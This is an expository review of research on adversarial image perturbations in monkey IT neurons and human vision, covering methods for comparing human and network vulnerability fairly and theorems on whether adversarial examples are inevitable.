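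All these images show that a model can find very effective stimuli when the stimuli can look like anything, but an adversarial attack has to start from a given picture and stay close to it.

### Human faces altered towards monkey faces

In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) limited how much an image could be changed and also defined what counted as an error. They recorded from face-selective sites in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of two monkeys and trained a simple classifier to tell from the responses whether the monkey was looking at a human or a monkey face. The classifier was right about 98% of the time on unaltered faces. An altered human face counted as a success if the classifier labeled the response to it "monkey face".

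The perturbations had ℓ2 norms between about 21 and 43, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, and most were plainly visible. The researchers computed them in several ways. One used a network fitted to 22 of the face-selective neurons. Another used CycleGAN, a system that learns to translate one category of picture into another, and blended each human face with its translation. At the largest perturbation size allowed, CycleGAN succeeded on 21% of human faces, the best method based on the fitted network on 19%, and simple blending with the most similar monkey face on 10%. Turning monkey faces into human ones was easier, with success rates of up to 69%, and simple blending towards a human face worked best in that direction.

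One control weakens the result for CycleGAN. When Yuan and colleagues turned its perturbations upside down before adding them, 16% of the faces still counted as successes, which is not reliably lower than the 21% without flipping. They suspect that the flipped patterns still contained pieces of monkey face that the neurons respond to. None of the other 13 controls exceeded 4%, so loss of image quality does not explain the successes in general.

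They also computed adversarial examples on 14 ordinary networks at once, much as Elsayed and colleagues had done in 2018. These fooled the networks but had essentially no effect on the monkeys' neurons or on people, who saw each picture for 1.5 seconds. The monkey and human data agreed about as well as differences between individuals allow, while the networks' answers to the altered pictures correlated only weakly with either. The model fitted to neurons in a single round on natural pictures explained around 40% of the variation in responses to new natural pictures, but it failed to predict responses to the altered ones.

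### How far a small change can move an IT site

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, ran the loop for six days with a better model and much smaller limits on image changes. They began with a robustified ResNet50 and refitted it each night to one monkey's responses at 21 IT sites, including responses to that day's attack images.

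They needed a measure that applies equally to a neuron and to a unit in a network. If r(x) is the response to picture x, the sensitivity at budget ε is the largest change that any perturbation δ within the budget can cause:

s(x, ε) = max |r(x) − r(x + δ)|, with the ℓ2 norm of δ at most ε.

The normalised adversarial sensitivity is the average of this over many pictures, divided by σ, the standard deviation of the response across unaltered pictures. A value of 1 means the attack moves the response as far as it typically varies between unaltered pictures. If a site's firing rate has a standard deviation of 40 spikes per second across unaltered pictures, and attacks at a given budget move it by 60 on average, its normalised sensitivity at that budget is 1.5.

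The activations of units near the output of a standard ResNet50 changed by more than ten times their normal variation. The IT sites were roughly ten times less sensitive than those units, as expected if primate vision is robust. But the units of two networks trained to be robust, both at an ℓ2 budget of 3, were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites.

Perturbations could also override the sites' preferences among categories. For each of 17 sites, the researchers took pictures from whichever of 1,000 categories drove it least and perturbed them to raise its response. According to the main text, a budget slightly over 2.5 was enough, on average, to match the response to the site's favourite category, but the figure caption gives an average of 4.0, and 2.5 for one example site. A perturbation with a norm of 4, spread evenly over the picture, shifts each pixel value by less than 3 on the 0-to-255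 scale. At a budget of 10, the perturbed pictures drove the sites to about 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for their preferred categories. A site that normally preferred pressure gauges could thus respond most strongly to a picture of a dog. Most of the altered pictures did not come to resemble the preferred category.

Every site responded more strongly as the budget grew from 1 to 10, and a closer study of three sites found the same trend for most individual pictures. A budget of 1 allows less change than turning a single pixel from black to white, which has a norm of √3, or about 1.73. When 50 people had to say whether two pictures shown in quick succession were identical, they detected perturbations of norm 1 with 51% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

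Guo and colleagues describe their figures for the neurons as a lower bound. To attack a network unit, they used its exact gradient and kept the best of 100 searches from random starting points. To attack a neuron, they had to rely on transfer from an imperfect model of it, so they could have missed a stronger perturbation. The daily results support this interpretation. At ε = 1, the measured effect grew 2.7-fold between the second and sixth days, as the data for fitting the model grew from 20,000 to 100,000 samples. This growth presumably reflects a better attack rather than a change in the neurons.

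Noise could push the estimate the other way. A site's response varies even when the picture stays the same, and averaging the sizes of the changes would count this variation as an effect. Guo and colleagues therefore counted a change as positive if it went in the direction the previous day's model had predicted, and as negative otherwise. Random fluctuations then cancel out, and wrong predictions lower the estimate.

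The comparison uses 21 sites in one animal and treats IT as equivalent to a network's last layer before its output, a correspondence Guo and colleagues call loose. Within those limits, better attacks on the same sites could only widen the gap in the networks' favour. However, the result compares single units, not how well monkeys and networks recognise attacked pictures.

### Moving chosen sites and leaving others alone

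Raising one site's response may disturb many others. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) tried to control both the intended change and the disturbance. They recorded from about ten IT sites at a time in three monkeys, treated the responses as a point in a space with one dimension per site, and aimed to move that point in a chosen direction. They measured how far it moved in that direction and, separately, how far it moved in all others, adjusted for the number of sites. Both distances are in units of σ, and about 4σ covers a site's full normal range.

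The procedure took two days. On the first day, the team recorded responses to at least 10,000 photographs, and overnight they fitted a robustified network to those responses and computed perturbations for new pictures. On the second day, they showed the clean and perturbed versions about 40 times each. In three examples where they targeted one site out of seven, its response rose by an average of 5.4σ, 3.8σ and 3.5σ, while the other six sites mostly stayed close to their normal responses. The most responsive of the three reached 514 spikes per second, although no clean picture in the set had driven it above 294. When the goal involved several sites at once, responses typically moved by 2.7σ, about 2.6 times the side effect on a single picture. When averaged over many pictures, the side effects partly cancelled and the ratio rose to 4.9.

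The team also imitated free viewing with sequences of eight crops from smartphone photographs, each shown for 180 milliseconds. The effect was 2.9σ, compared with 3.2σ in the standard procedure. Each crop needed its own perturbation, because the model predicted that one fixed pattern added to every picture would have no net effect. Using the method on a freely moving eye would therefore require predicting each view and computing its perturbation in time.

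These perturbations looked nearly invisible to the researchers, who did not measure whether other viewers could see them. The ratios may also overstate the precision, because the experiment could only measure side effects at the recorded sites. IT has roughly 10 million neurons, and the perturbations may have changed the activity of many that were not recorded. Even at the recorded sites, the model predicted larger effects and better precision than the monkeys showed.

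### Why a model that predicts neurons can fail to drive them

A model that predicts neurons' responses to natural images well may still be poor at computing images that drive those neurons. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, fitted an ordinary ResNet-50 and a robustified one to the same face-selective sites in IT. The two predicted responses to new photographs about equally well. The researchers then used each model to alter ten photographs in 11 graded steps, from images that should suppress a site to images that should excite it. In the first monkey, the correlation between intended and measured responses averaged 0.86 for the robustified model and 0.47 for the ordinary one. In the second, it was 0.71 and 0.31. On images designed to make the two models' predictions differ, only the robustified model's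 predictions correlated positively with the recordings.

A larger version of the study covered five macaques, three visual areas and ten networks. *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (Wang, 2025) reports that most of the networks again predicted responses to natural images about equally well, but the adversarially trained ones consistently produced images that changed neurons' activity as intended. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) adds that the unsuccessful networks tended to produce fine-grained patterns that had little effect on neurons. Some of these networks could still predict which images made by other networks would work.

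Their explanation comes from the regression that fits the weights w. Some image features hardly vary across natural photographs, so an error in their weights does little harm to predictions, and fitting the data does little to correct it. But an attack moves the image along w, so the error then matters.

Suppose a neuron responds only to a feature with variance 100, and the fitted model correctly gives that feature a weight of 1 but also gives a weight of 3 to an irrelevant feature with variance 0.01. On natural photographs, the mistake adds only 3² × 0.01 = 0.09 to the variance of the prediction, which is too little to notice next to the correct 100. But an attack along the weights (1, 3) changes the irrelevant feature three times as much as the one that drives the neuron. The same model can still predict the neuron's response to an image made with a better model, because that image barely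 changes the irrelevant feature.

Adversarial training seems to reduce such errors by making the network less sensitive to fine patterns. This also fits the experiments on people, where perturbations computed on robustified networks were by far the most effective.

Evidence from human brains is less direct. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, fitted networks to existing fMRI recordings from four people who had seen the same 1,000 images. They then attacked the fitted models, using perturbations with a norm of 5 in the main tests. Models built on standard networks changed their predictions drastically, and attacks computed on one had little effect on the others. Models built on robustified networks were much more stable. With larger perturbations, attacks on these models transferred better and changed the images in interpretable ways.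 For example, an attack aimed at a face-selective region made the picture more or less face-like.

McNeal and Ratan Murty acknowledge that they did not scan anyone viewing the new images. They treat the fragility of standard models as a departure from the brain because they assume that changes too small to see should not alter the brain's responses. The recordings by Guo and colleagues cast doubt on that assumption for individual neurons, although an fMRI voxel's response may be steadier because it pools so many of them. Direct evidence that robustified models fit human brains better comes from hearing. In *Neural prediction decorrelation reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves DNN prediction accuracy*, Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2026) synthesised sounds on which a standard and a robustified model made different predictions, then played them to people in a scanner.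 The robustified model predicted the responses substantially better in every region tested, whereas natural sounds had shown no difference between the models.

### From a driven neuron to a changed percept

Guo and colleagues presented their result as an apparent paradox, because primate vision seems robust but its neurons are not. They suggested that primate object recognition may be less robust than it appears, or that some unknown mechanism may correct the errors, either across the whole population of IT neurons or in a later area.

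Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, replied that there is no paradox, because one would arise only if IT represented each category by the activity of a few dedicated neurons. If the monkey still recognised the dog while a "pressure gauge" neuron fired at its maximum, then the monkey was not relying on that neuron to identify the object. They added that robust single neurons are neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust system. This is logically right, and it removes the need for a special error-correction mechanism. But their argument assumes that the attack did not fool the monkey. The experiment did not test this, because the monkey's only task was to keep its eyes still.

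A decision that pools the activity of many neurons can survive an attack on one of them but still be changed by a small shift in all of them. Suppose the choice between "cat" and "dog" depends on the total activity of 1,000 neurons, each of which responds more strongly to dogs by 0.2 standard deviations. The totals for a typical cat and a typical dog differ by 200 in these units, and the boundary lies 100 from each. If the image is a typical cat, driving one neuron up by 5 standard deviations moves the total by only 5, and the answer stays "cat". Raising all 1,000 neurons by just over 0.1 standard deviations would change the answer, although no single neuron's activity would be unusual.

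Gaziv and colleagues came closer to such an attack in 2025, since they could change the activity at about ten sites together in a chosen pattern. To change a decision, they would also have to know which pattern the rest of the brain interprets as "dog" and produce it across far more neurons. They suggest that many different states of IT may correspond to the same percept, which would explain why their pictures looked unchanged.

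In Yuan and colleagues' study, the classifier trained on neural responses classified 16% of the faces with upside-down CycleGAN perturbations as monkey faces, but people did not see them that way. The classifier used a small sample of neurons and was trained on unaltered pictures, so the brain may not make the same mistakes. In *Representation with a capital 'R'*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle similarly distinguish information that a system merely encodes from representation in a stronger sense, and propose measuring the latter by causal intervention.

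Activity in these areas can affect choices. In the 2025 study *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, model-guided electrical stimulation of high-level visual cortex changed what two monkeys reported seeing. But the stimulation bypassed the eye, so the study does not show that a small change to a picture could have the same effect.

Guo and colleagues propose applying their loop to behaviour by computing images, recording the viewer's answers, refitting the model to those answers and repeating. The 2023 experiments that made most viewers report a different object used networks without this refitting and needed perturbations with a norm of 30. If refitting helped as much as it did for neurons, a smaller perturbation might be enough.

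## How to compare human and machine vulnerability fairly

The experiments on images and neurons seem to give conflicting answers about whether brains or networks are easier to attack. People needed perturbations about twice as large as a similar network did, but single neurons in a monkey were slightly more sensitive than units in robustified networks. However, the attacks on people and on the similar network both relied on transfer, while those on network units used an exact gradient and those on neurons used only an estimate of the gradient. Vulnerability figures therefore mean little without a description of how each system was attacked.

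### What a system knows and what it does

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows from linguistics the distinction between competence, the knowledge or capacity a system has, and performance, what it does on a particular occasion. A native English speaker who says "swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim". Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, but this may only reflect poor motor control, since they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. Removing an obstacle to performance can also confirm a difference in competence. Chimpanzees raised near people do not learn to speak, perhaps because of their vocal tract, so researchers taught one American Sign Language. He learned some words but never acquired the grammar.

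Firestone recommends the same approach for machines. Researchers can give the machine the human limitation, give people the machine's limitation, or adapt the task to each. Lampinen (2024), in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, acknowledges a weakness in the distinction between competence and performance: claims about competence are hard to falsify, because a defender can always blame a failure on another obstacle. These claims become testable if researchers name the obstacle in advance, remove it and repeat the test.

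A difference between humans and machines may hold only for the systems tested. Firestone's example of a deep difference was judging whether two shapes are the same, a task on which nine convolutional networks stayed near chance after training. But in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) trained a deeper standard network on the same family of puzzles, and it reached high accuracy on all of them.

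### Five points to check

In their checklist, Funke and colleagues ask researchers to isolate the property they claim to test, match the conditions for both systems, and check whether the finding holds for other stimuli. Researchers should also distinguish a mechanism that is sufficient for a task from one that is necessary, and avoid assuming that a machine that succeeds at a task reasons as a human does.

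One of their experiments shows why the last two matter. People distinguished closed outlines from open ones 88% of the time, and a trained network did so almost perfectly. But the network's accuracy fell almost to chance when the lines changed colour or width, which suggests it had not learned what a closed outline is. People did just as well with white lines as with black. A second network, which could only use patches 33 pixels wide, still reached nearly 90%, partly because short line ends revealed which outlines were open.

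A fair comparison also tests humans and machines under matched conditions. Earlier researchers cropped photographs step by step until people no longer recognised the object. Human recognition dropped suddenly at the last step, by 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, but machine vision algorithms dropped by only 0.14 on the same crops. The researchers concluded that human vision uses critical features that machines lack. Funke and colleagues repeated the search using a network's answers instead of people's to choose the crops, and the network's confidence dropped by 0.99. The size of this drop can't be compared directly with the human one, which measures a share of viewers, but the network also has a sharp limit, at different crops.

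Searching for inputs that make one system fail, then testing another system on the same inputs, puts the first system at a disadvantage. Most adversarial research disadvantages networks in this way, because it searches for images that fool them and then shows those images to people.

### Matching the attack

The attacker's access is the hardest condition to match. If a network fails on every white-box image and people fail on a tenth of the images computed on some other network, comparing the two rates means comparing different attacks as much as different targets. In a fair comparison, the attacker has no contact with either target or collects the same number of answers from each. The machine must also be a held-out model, one not used to compute the images, like the surrogate that Gaziv and colleagues used in 2023.

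Viewing time matters because an ordinary feedforward network processes a picture once, while a person can keep looking. Funke and colleagues point out that viewing time has no direct equivalent in such a network, so experimenters should choose it to suit the ability they are studying. A fraction of a second suits core object recognition. It would be a mistake to use people's resistance after a long look as evidence about this rapid first stage, or to judge human vision as a whole by errors people make when rushed.

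The two systems should also receive the same picture. Firestone notes that some perturbations are too small to change a single bit on an ordinary display, so people never see them. Their failure to affect people is therefore not evidence that human vision is more robust. Blurring the network's input to imitate the retina addresses part of this problem, and Firestone took the 2018 attack on hurried viewers as evidence that blurring narrows the gap between humans and machines. The 2023 follow-up found no reliably strong effect of the simulated retina, so differences in input probably explain less of the gap than he supposed.

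The answer options can also create or hide a difference between people and machines, as the dispute over people's guesses about abstract "fooling images" showed. Recording only one answer hides near misses. Shown a teapot with the surface of a golf ball, many networks answer "golf ball" and people answer "teapot", but "golf ball" might well be a person's second choice. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) used a format that suits both people and networks. People chose among 16 everyday categories, and the study converted each network's 1,000 labels into the same 16 by averaging the probabilities within each category, for example over all breeds of dog.

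### Practice, and an inflated picture of people

Unequal preparation led researchers to a wrong conclusion about how well language models handle grammar. In "The lawyers that the neighbour beside the shops avoids are rich", the verb "avoids" has to agree with "neighbour", although the other two nouns are plural. The people tested in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) had 40 practice trials and received feedback after every answer. Later tests gave language models only the beginning of such a sentence and compared the probabilities they assigned to the singular and plural verbs. The models did worse than chance in the hardest condition, and the researchers concluded that Transformers, the usual architecture of language models, are fundamentally limited at this kind of agreement.

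Lampinen placed a few correct sentences before each test sentence as a rough substitute for practice. With two short examples, Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, made fewer errors than people in every condition. With eight, its error rate stayed below 10% in every condition. Even eight examples without any nesting were enough for it to beat people in the hardest condition, so the examples probably helped mainly by signalling that correct grammar was wanted. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) accepts the revised conclusion that these models handle such sentences as well as people do. The comparison is still imperfect, because the people were tested in Italian and could respond until the end of the sentence, while the model was tested in English and had to choose at the verb. It is also unknown whether a model could learn this from a human amount of language.

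Lampinen then examined the human data more closely and found that people did not clearly do better than chance when they first saw the hardest structures after practice. Only 55 people completed the experiment, and each saw the key structure five times, so this is weak evidence about how people learn. But it undermines the assumption that they could handle these structures from the start.

Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, uses "anthropofabulation" to mean judging a non-human system against an exaggerated idea of human ability. His examples include studies that tested children on a familiar caregiver's lap and chimpanzees with strangers behind Plexiglas. In robustness research, the equivalent mistake is to assume that people would label every attacked image correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people would label about 90% of attacked tiny photographs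 correctly, so a network at 74% was about 16 points behind people, not the 26 that this assumption implies. Buckner's argument removes bad evidence that networks and people differ, but it does not show that they work alike, and he does not claim that it does.

### Same accuracy, different errors

Two systems can have equal accuracy and still fail on different images. Geirhos and colleagues therefore proposed error consistency, which measures whether two systems are right and wrong on the same ones. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share of images equal to

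c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

If c_obs is the share on which this actually happens, error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Suppose a person and a network see the same 100 attacked images and each misclassifies 20. Both have an accuracy of 80%, so if their errors were independent, we would expect them to be both right or both wrong on a proportion c_exp = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68 of the images. Whether their actual agreement is higher or lower than this depends on how many errors they share.

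| Images both get wrong | Images both get right | c_obs | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 10 | 70 | 0.80 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 64 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 0 | 60 | 0.60 | −0.25 |

Geirhos and colleagues tested pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The average κ between two people was 0.331, but between people and ResNet-50, a standard network, it was only 0.068. Between networks, κ was much higher, reaching 0.793 for one pair even though one network had 18 layers and the other had 121. So if an attack transfers better to a held-out network than to people, part of the reason may be that the held-out network resembles the guide.

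Two systems can have a high κ and still use different methods, just as two different sorting algorithms can produce the same sorted list. κ also does not depend on which wrong answer each system gives. If a person labels an altered image of a cat as a dog and a network labels it as a truck, this counts as agreement, so a study of targeted attacks should also record how often each chose the target.

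Another weakness of the formula is that unequal accuracies limit how high κ can go, as *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) shows. If one system gets every image wrong, κ is zero whatever the other does, so κ is uninformative when a white-box attack reduces a network's accuracy to zero. When the accuracies are equal, κ is the share of outcomes that one system would have to copy from the other to reach the observed agreement, if it answered independently the rest of the time. In the second row of the table, that share would be 37.5%.

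Klein and colleagues also found that researchers had been reporting κ without a margin of error. They estimate one by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random trials from the data, with replacement, and recalculating κ each time. In their simulations, the 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials. When they reanalysed a comparison of people with 52 networks, people still agreed with one another more than networks agreed with them. The overall ranking of the networks was fairly stable, but the intervals of neighbouring networks overlapped, so it was unclear which of them was closer to people. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per system and an accuracy of around 75%, never above 90%.

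### How well people predict one another

People also disagree with each other, which limits how closely any model can match an individual. The noise ceiling is the level of agreement between people on the same images. Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by their resemblance to the brain, divides a network's κ by the κ between people. With the figures above, ResNet-50 would score 0.068/0.331, about a fifth of the ceiling. Differences in accuracy could explain part of that shortfall, since accuracy often differs more between a person and a network than between two people.

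The ceiling also depends on whose answers are used as the prediction. In the experiment by Reznik and colleagues, the majority verdict of the other participants predicted an individual's answer better than a single other participant's answer did. Individual mistakes affect the majority verdict less, so a model that reproduced that verdict could score higher than another person would.

Scoring people by their majority answer can hide individual errors, which matter because an attacker may need to deceive only one person, such as a single bank clerk. Suppose ten people view the same ten altered pictures. Each person misclassifies three, and three people get each picture wrong. The majority is right about all ten pictures, so its error rate is zero, although 30% of the individual answers were wrong. Geirhos and colleagues criticise earlier work for measuring image-by-image consistency only after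 combining participants.

### A specimen protocol

Recent studies meet some of these conditions. Reznik and colleagues, for example, included held-out networks and measured agreement between people, but did not limit viewing time or measure how large a change each system could withstand. An experiment on that question might proceed as follows (the numbers are illustrative).

1. **Define an error.** Count the original label as correct. Have a separate group label the altered pictures without a time limit, and report separately any picture that most of them give a new label.
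2. **Compute the attack.** Take 3,000 photographs from 16 everyday classes, with others for a pilot. Use a robustified guide model to perturb each one towards another class, chosen at random. Save the results as ordinary image files of 224 × 224 pixels. Collect no answers from either target at this stage.
3. **Choose the targets.** Recruit 20 people, and select a network whose architecture and training images differ from the guide's.
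4. **Give both sides practice.** Let people sort 40 unaltered photographs with feedback, and fit the network's output to the same 16 classes on unaltered photographs. Neither side practises on altered pictures, because that would be a form of adversarial training.
5. **Run the pilot.** Test both targets at several perturbation budgets and record the budget at which each loses half its correct answers. For the main test, use the budget at which people are right about half the time. At that level, as Klein and colleagues show, κ can be read as the share of copied outcomes even if the network's accuracy is different.
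6. **Run the main test.** Assign 1,000 photographs at random to each of three conditions: unaltered, perturbed, and perturbed with the pattern upside down. Show everyone the same files for 200 milliseconds in the centre of the visual field, with 16 answer buttons and a different random order for each person. Give the network the same files and a single pass through each.
7. **Analyse individuals.** For each person and for the network, report the accuracy in every condition and how often the answer was the target class. Calculate κ on the perturbed pictures for every pair of people and for every person paired with the network, with bootstrapped intervals.
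8. **Settle the interpretation in advance.** If people withstand a larger budget than the network, they are more resistant to attacks that transfer from this guide, but they might still be vulnerable to one fitted to human answers. If the κ between people and the network comes close to the κ between people, the attack tends to defeat both on the same pictures. If it stays near zero while both make many errors, they are probably failing for different reasons.

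## Whether brains lack adversarial examples or only resist the attacks we can mount

None of the experiments described so far made people misname a clearly visible photograph with a change too small to notice. Human vision may be stable against such changes, or it may be fragile in ways that researchers cannot yet exploit.

For a given person, task and viewing time, let d(x) be the norm of the smallest perturbation that changes the person's usual answer to picture x. The robustness hypothesis is that d(x) exceeds a budget ε for nearly all photographs. The hidden-vulnerability hypothesis is that d(x) is at most ε for most photographs, but known attacks do not find the perturbation. Either hypothesis can be true at one budget and false at another. A successful attack puts an upper limit on d(x), but we can't infer a lower limit when an attack fails, because a better one might have succeeded.

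Under both hypotheses, the perturbation norm an attack needs should fall as the models used to guide attacks come closer to human vision. If vision is robust to perturbations of norm ε, the required norm will level off above ε. If vision has a hidden vulnerability, the required norm will keep falling past ε, and people will start to misname pictures that look unaltered to them. In practice, a stalled search looks the same as one that has reached the true minimum. The case for robustness would be stronger if attacks guided by several very different models, each refitted to human answers, stopped improving at about the same norm.

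The argument for hidden vulnerability has three premises:

1. A classifier that makes some errors, on inputs with many dimensions, has an error close to most inputs.
2. Human vision is a classifier of this kind.
3. Researchers cannot compute the gradient of a person's answers, so they would miss these errors even if they were everywhere.

### Why errors lie close to most inputs

In many dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator. A plane that cuts off even 1% of the surface must therefore pass near the centre. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use a theorem based on similar geometry, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Take a photograph and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of its n pixel values. If a classifier misclassifies a share μ of these noisy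 copies, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within an ℓ2 distance of

−σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

from a picture that the classifier gets wrong. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The theorem assumes that the classifier always gives the same answer to the same picture and that the noise leaves the correct label unchanged. It assumes nothing about how the classifier works.

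In their example, σ is 0.1 and the classifier errs on 1% of the noisy copies. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the distance is 0.23. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the noise has a typical norm of 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.54. A 1% error rate under noise of that size thus implies that most of the noisy copies are less than one-twentieth of that norm away from an error. The distance of 0.23 does not depend on n, while the norm of the noise grows with √n, so for an image with 150,528 values the norm would be about 170 times the distance.

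*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) reports the same pattern in an artificial task. A network had to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or on one of radius 1.3. It made no errors on 20 million random points, but a deliberate search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. The paper also proves that, for this dataset, any classifier with a fixed error rate has errors at an average distance from random points that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of dimensions. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) cites a similar result for strings of n bits, where an attacker who can flip on the order of √n bits can raise the error rate from 1% to 50%.

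These results depend on the classifier making errors. When Gilmer and colleagues trained a network whose structure suited the two spheres, it learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. People make errors, so this exception does not apply to them.

### What the theorems imply for people

Random noise begins to impair human recognition at a norm of roughly 30, which for a picture with 150,528 values means a σ of about 0.08. If people misnamed 1% of pictures at that level, then by the formula half of the noisy copies would lie within about 0.18 of a misnamed one. People could hardly see such a small change, since the viewers tested by Guo and colleagues were close to guessing at detecting changes with a norm of 1.

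This calculation applies to noisy copies, and a clean photograph can be much safer. For example, a viewer might name every copy correctly up to a noise norm of just over 30 and misname every copy beyond it. Most noisy copies would then lie close to that limit, consistent with the theorem, but the clean photograph would be 30 away from the nearest error. Ford and colleagues also measured the distance from clean pictures to the nearest error. For ordinary networks, the distances were about what a flat boundary would produce, and with a flat boundary the formula holds for clean pictures too. For a robustified network, they were larger. Nobody knows whether human vision is more like the ordinary networks or the robustified one.

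The theorem also requires a fixed set of misclassified pictures, and people's answers vary. Someone who presses the wrong button on 1% of trials through inattention has a 1% error rate, but there may be no picture that this person usually misnames. Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, get around this by imagining a room with a person and a monitor. The system stores the person's first answer to each picture and repeats it whenever the picture returns. Each picture therefore has one fixed label, even if the first answer was a slip. Among the vast number of pictures close to any photograph, some would be mislabeled in this way. They would count as nearby errors, but an attacker could not know in advance which ones they were.

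Dai and Gifford prove a bound for every possible classifier of pictures with n × n pixels, h colour channels and b bits per value. In any class that contains at most half of all possible pictures, less than a share r of the members can withstand every ℓ2 change of size

√(2 ln(2/r)) + 2n√h / 2ᵇ.

For colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, with r set to 1%, the budget comes to 3.26 + 3.03, or about 6.3. A change within that budget can therefore move more than 99% of the images in the class to a different class, whether the classifier is a network or a person.

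However, the 99% refers to all possible pictures in the class, and real photographs are such a tiny fraction of these that every photograph ever taken could belong to the other 1%. The bound also does not guarantee that an attacker can choose the new label. Dai and Gifford assume that people would leave at least half of all possible pictures, mostly static, without a label. The theorem then guarantees only that a labelled picture can be changed into an unlabelled one, so an attacker might be able to make a banana unrecognisable but not make it look like a crocodile.

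Two images can also be "close" when the difference between them is easy to see. Dai and Gifford overlay a thin line drawing of a parachute on a photograph and on random noise. The drawing alters few pixels, but anyone can see the parachute. Dai and Gifford explicitly interpret their result as being about visible changes.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, derived a bound for pictures drawn from a particular class, such as photographs of cats. Let U be the highest density of the class, compared with a density of 1 if pictures were spread evenly over the whole space. If the classifier assigns the class to no more than half of that space, a random picture from the class is misclassified or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance ε with a probability of at least

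1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

For evenly spread pictures and ε = 1, this is 99.97%. But neighbouring pixels in photographs resemble each other, which makes U very large. If a class restricted 150 of its 150,528 pixel values to half their range and spread everything else evenly, its density would be 2¹⁵⁰, or about 10⁴⁵, and the formula would give a negative number even at ε = 3.9. The class could still be vulnerable, but the theorem would no longer guarantee it.

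A thought experiment by Shafahi and colleagues shows that the number of pixels does not cause vulnerability. If every pixel of a handwritten digit becomes a block of identical pixels, the perturbation needed to fool the best possible classifier grows in proportion to the picture's norm, so the larger digits are no easier to attack. Small photographs proved far easier to attack than digits with about the same number of pixel values, even after adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable ill-posed, because the limit on robustness depends on the data, the norm and the attacker. Their theorems allow for a hidden human vulnerability but do not establish one for clean photographs.

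### The missing gradient

One backward pass through a network gives the gradient for every value in a picture. With a person, an experimenter can only alter the picture and see whether the answers change. Suppose a small change to one pixel value would raise the share of "crocodile" answers from 50% to 52%, a generous assumption for the attacker. After N trials, the standard error of a share near 50% is 0.5/√N, so the shift equals two standard errors only after 2,500 trials. At two seconds per trial, testing all 150,528 values would take about 24 years without a break. Experimenters can reduce the number of tests by using a guide model to choose which changes to try, but then they find only the weaknesses that can be identified from that model.

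Research on networks shows that an attack can fail even when adversarial examples exist. Ford and colleagues distinguish defences that work from those that only make the gradient vanish, which stops the usual search without removing the errors. Shafahi and colleagues describe how researchers broke a series of defences presented at a single conference in 2018. Human vision similarly seemed stable against perturbations with a norm of 30 until experimenters replaced ordinary guide models with robustified ones.

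Failed attacks on people are weak evidence of robustness because attackers lack the brain's gradient, but the missing gradient doesn't show that people are vulnerable. The argument from the missing gradient is testable only if its proponents predict in advance how much smaller the necessary perturbation should become after a given improvement in the method guiding the attack. Adversarial examples for people may also exist but take too much computation to find, as Shafahi and colleagues note for networks. People would then be safe in practice for as long as the search remained infeasible.

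### The crocodile conjecture

Wichmann and Geirhos defend the robustness hypothesis with their "crocodile conjecture", which is that no perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of at most 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, can make people classify a photograph of bananas as a crocodile. Perturbations within that limit can make a standard ResNet-50 answer "crocodile", "baseball" or "power drill", whichever the attacker chooses. They concede that, strictly speaking, nobody knows whether people have adversarial examples, and they describe a demonstration that would convince them. Viewers would have to choose between "banana" and "crocodile" after seeing the altered picture in the centre of their visual field for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds.

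They do not specify how many viewers must answer "crocodile". A sensible threshold would be well above the half expected from guessing.

Wichmann and Geirhos reject three kinds of image as human adversarial examples, because an attack on a network can start from any picture and aim at any wrong answer. Hard images cause errors without any alteration. Ambiguous images, such as the drawing that looks like both a rabbit and a duck, work only because of what they depict. Illusions depend on a particular arrangement of shapes or viewing angle. If people did have adversarial examples, they might count as a new type of illusion, but no known illusion can make an arbitrary photograph look like something else.

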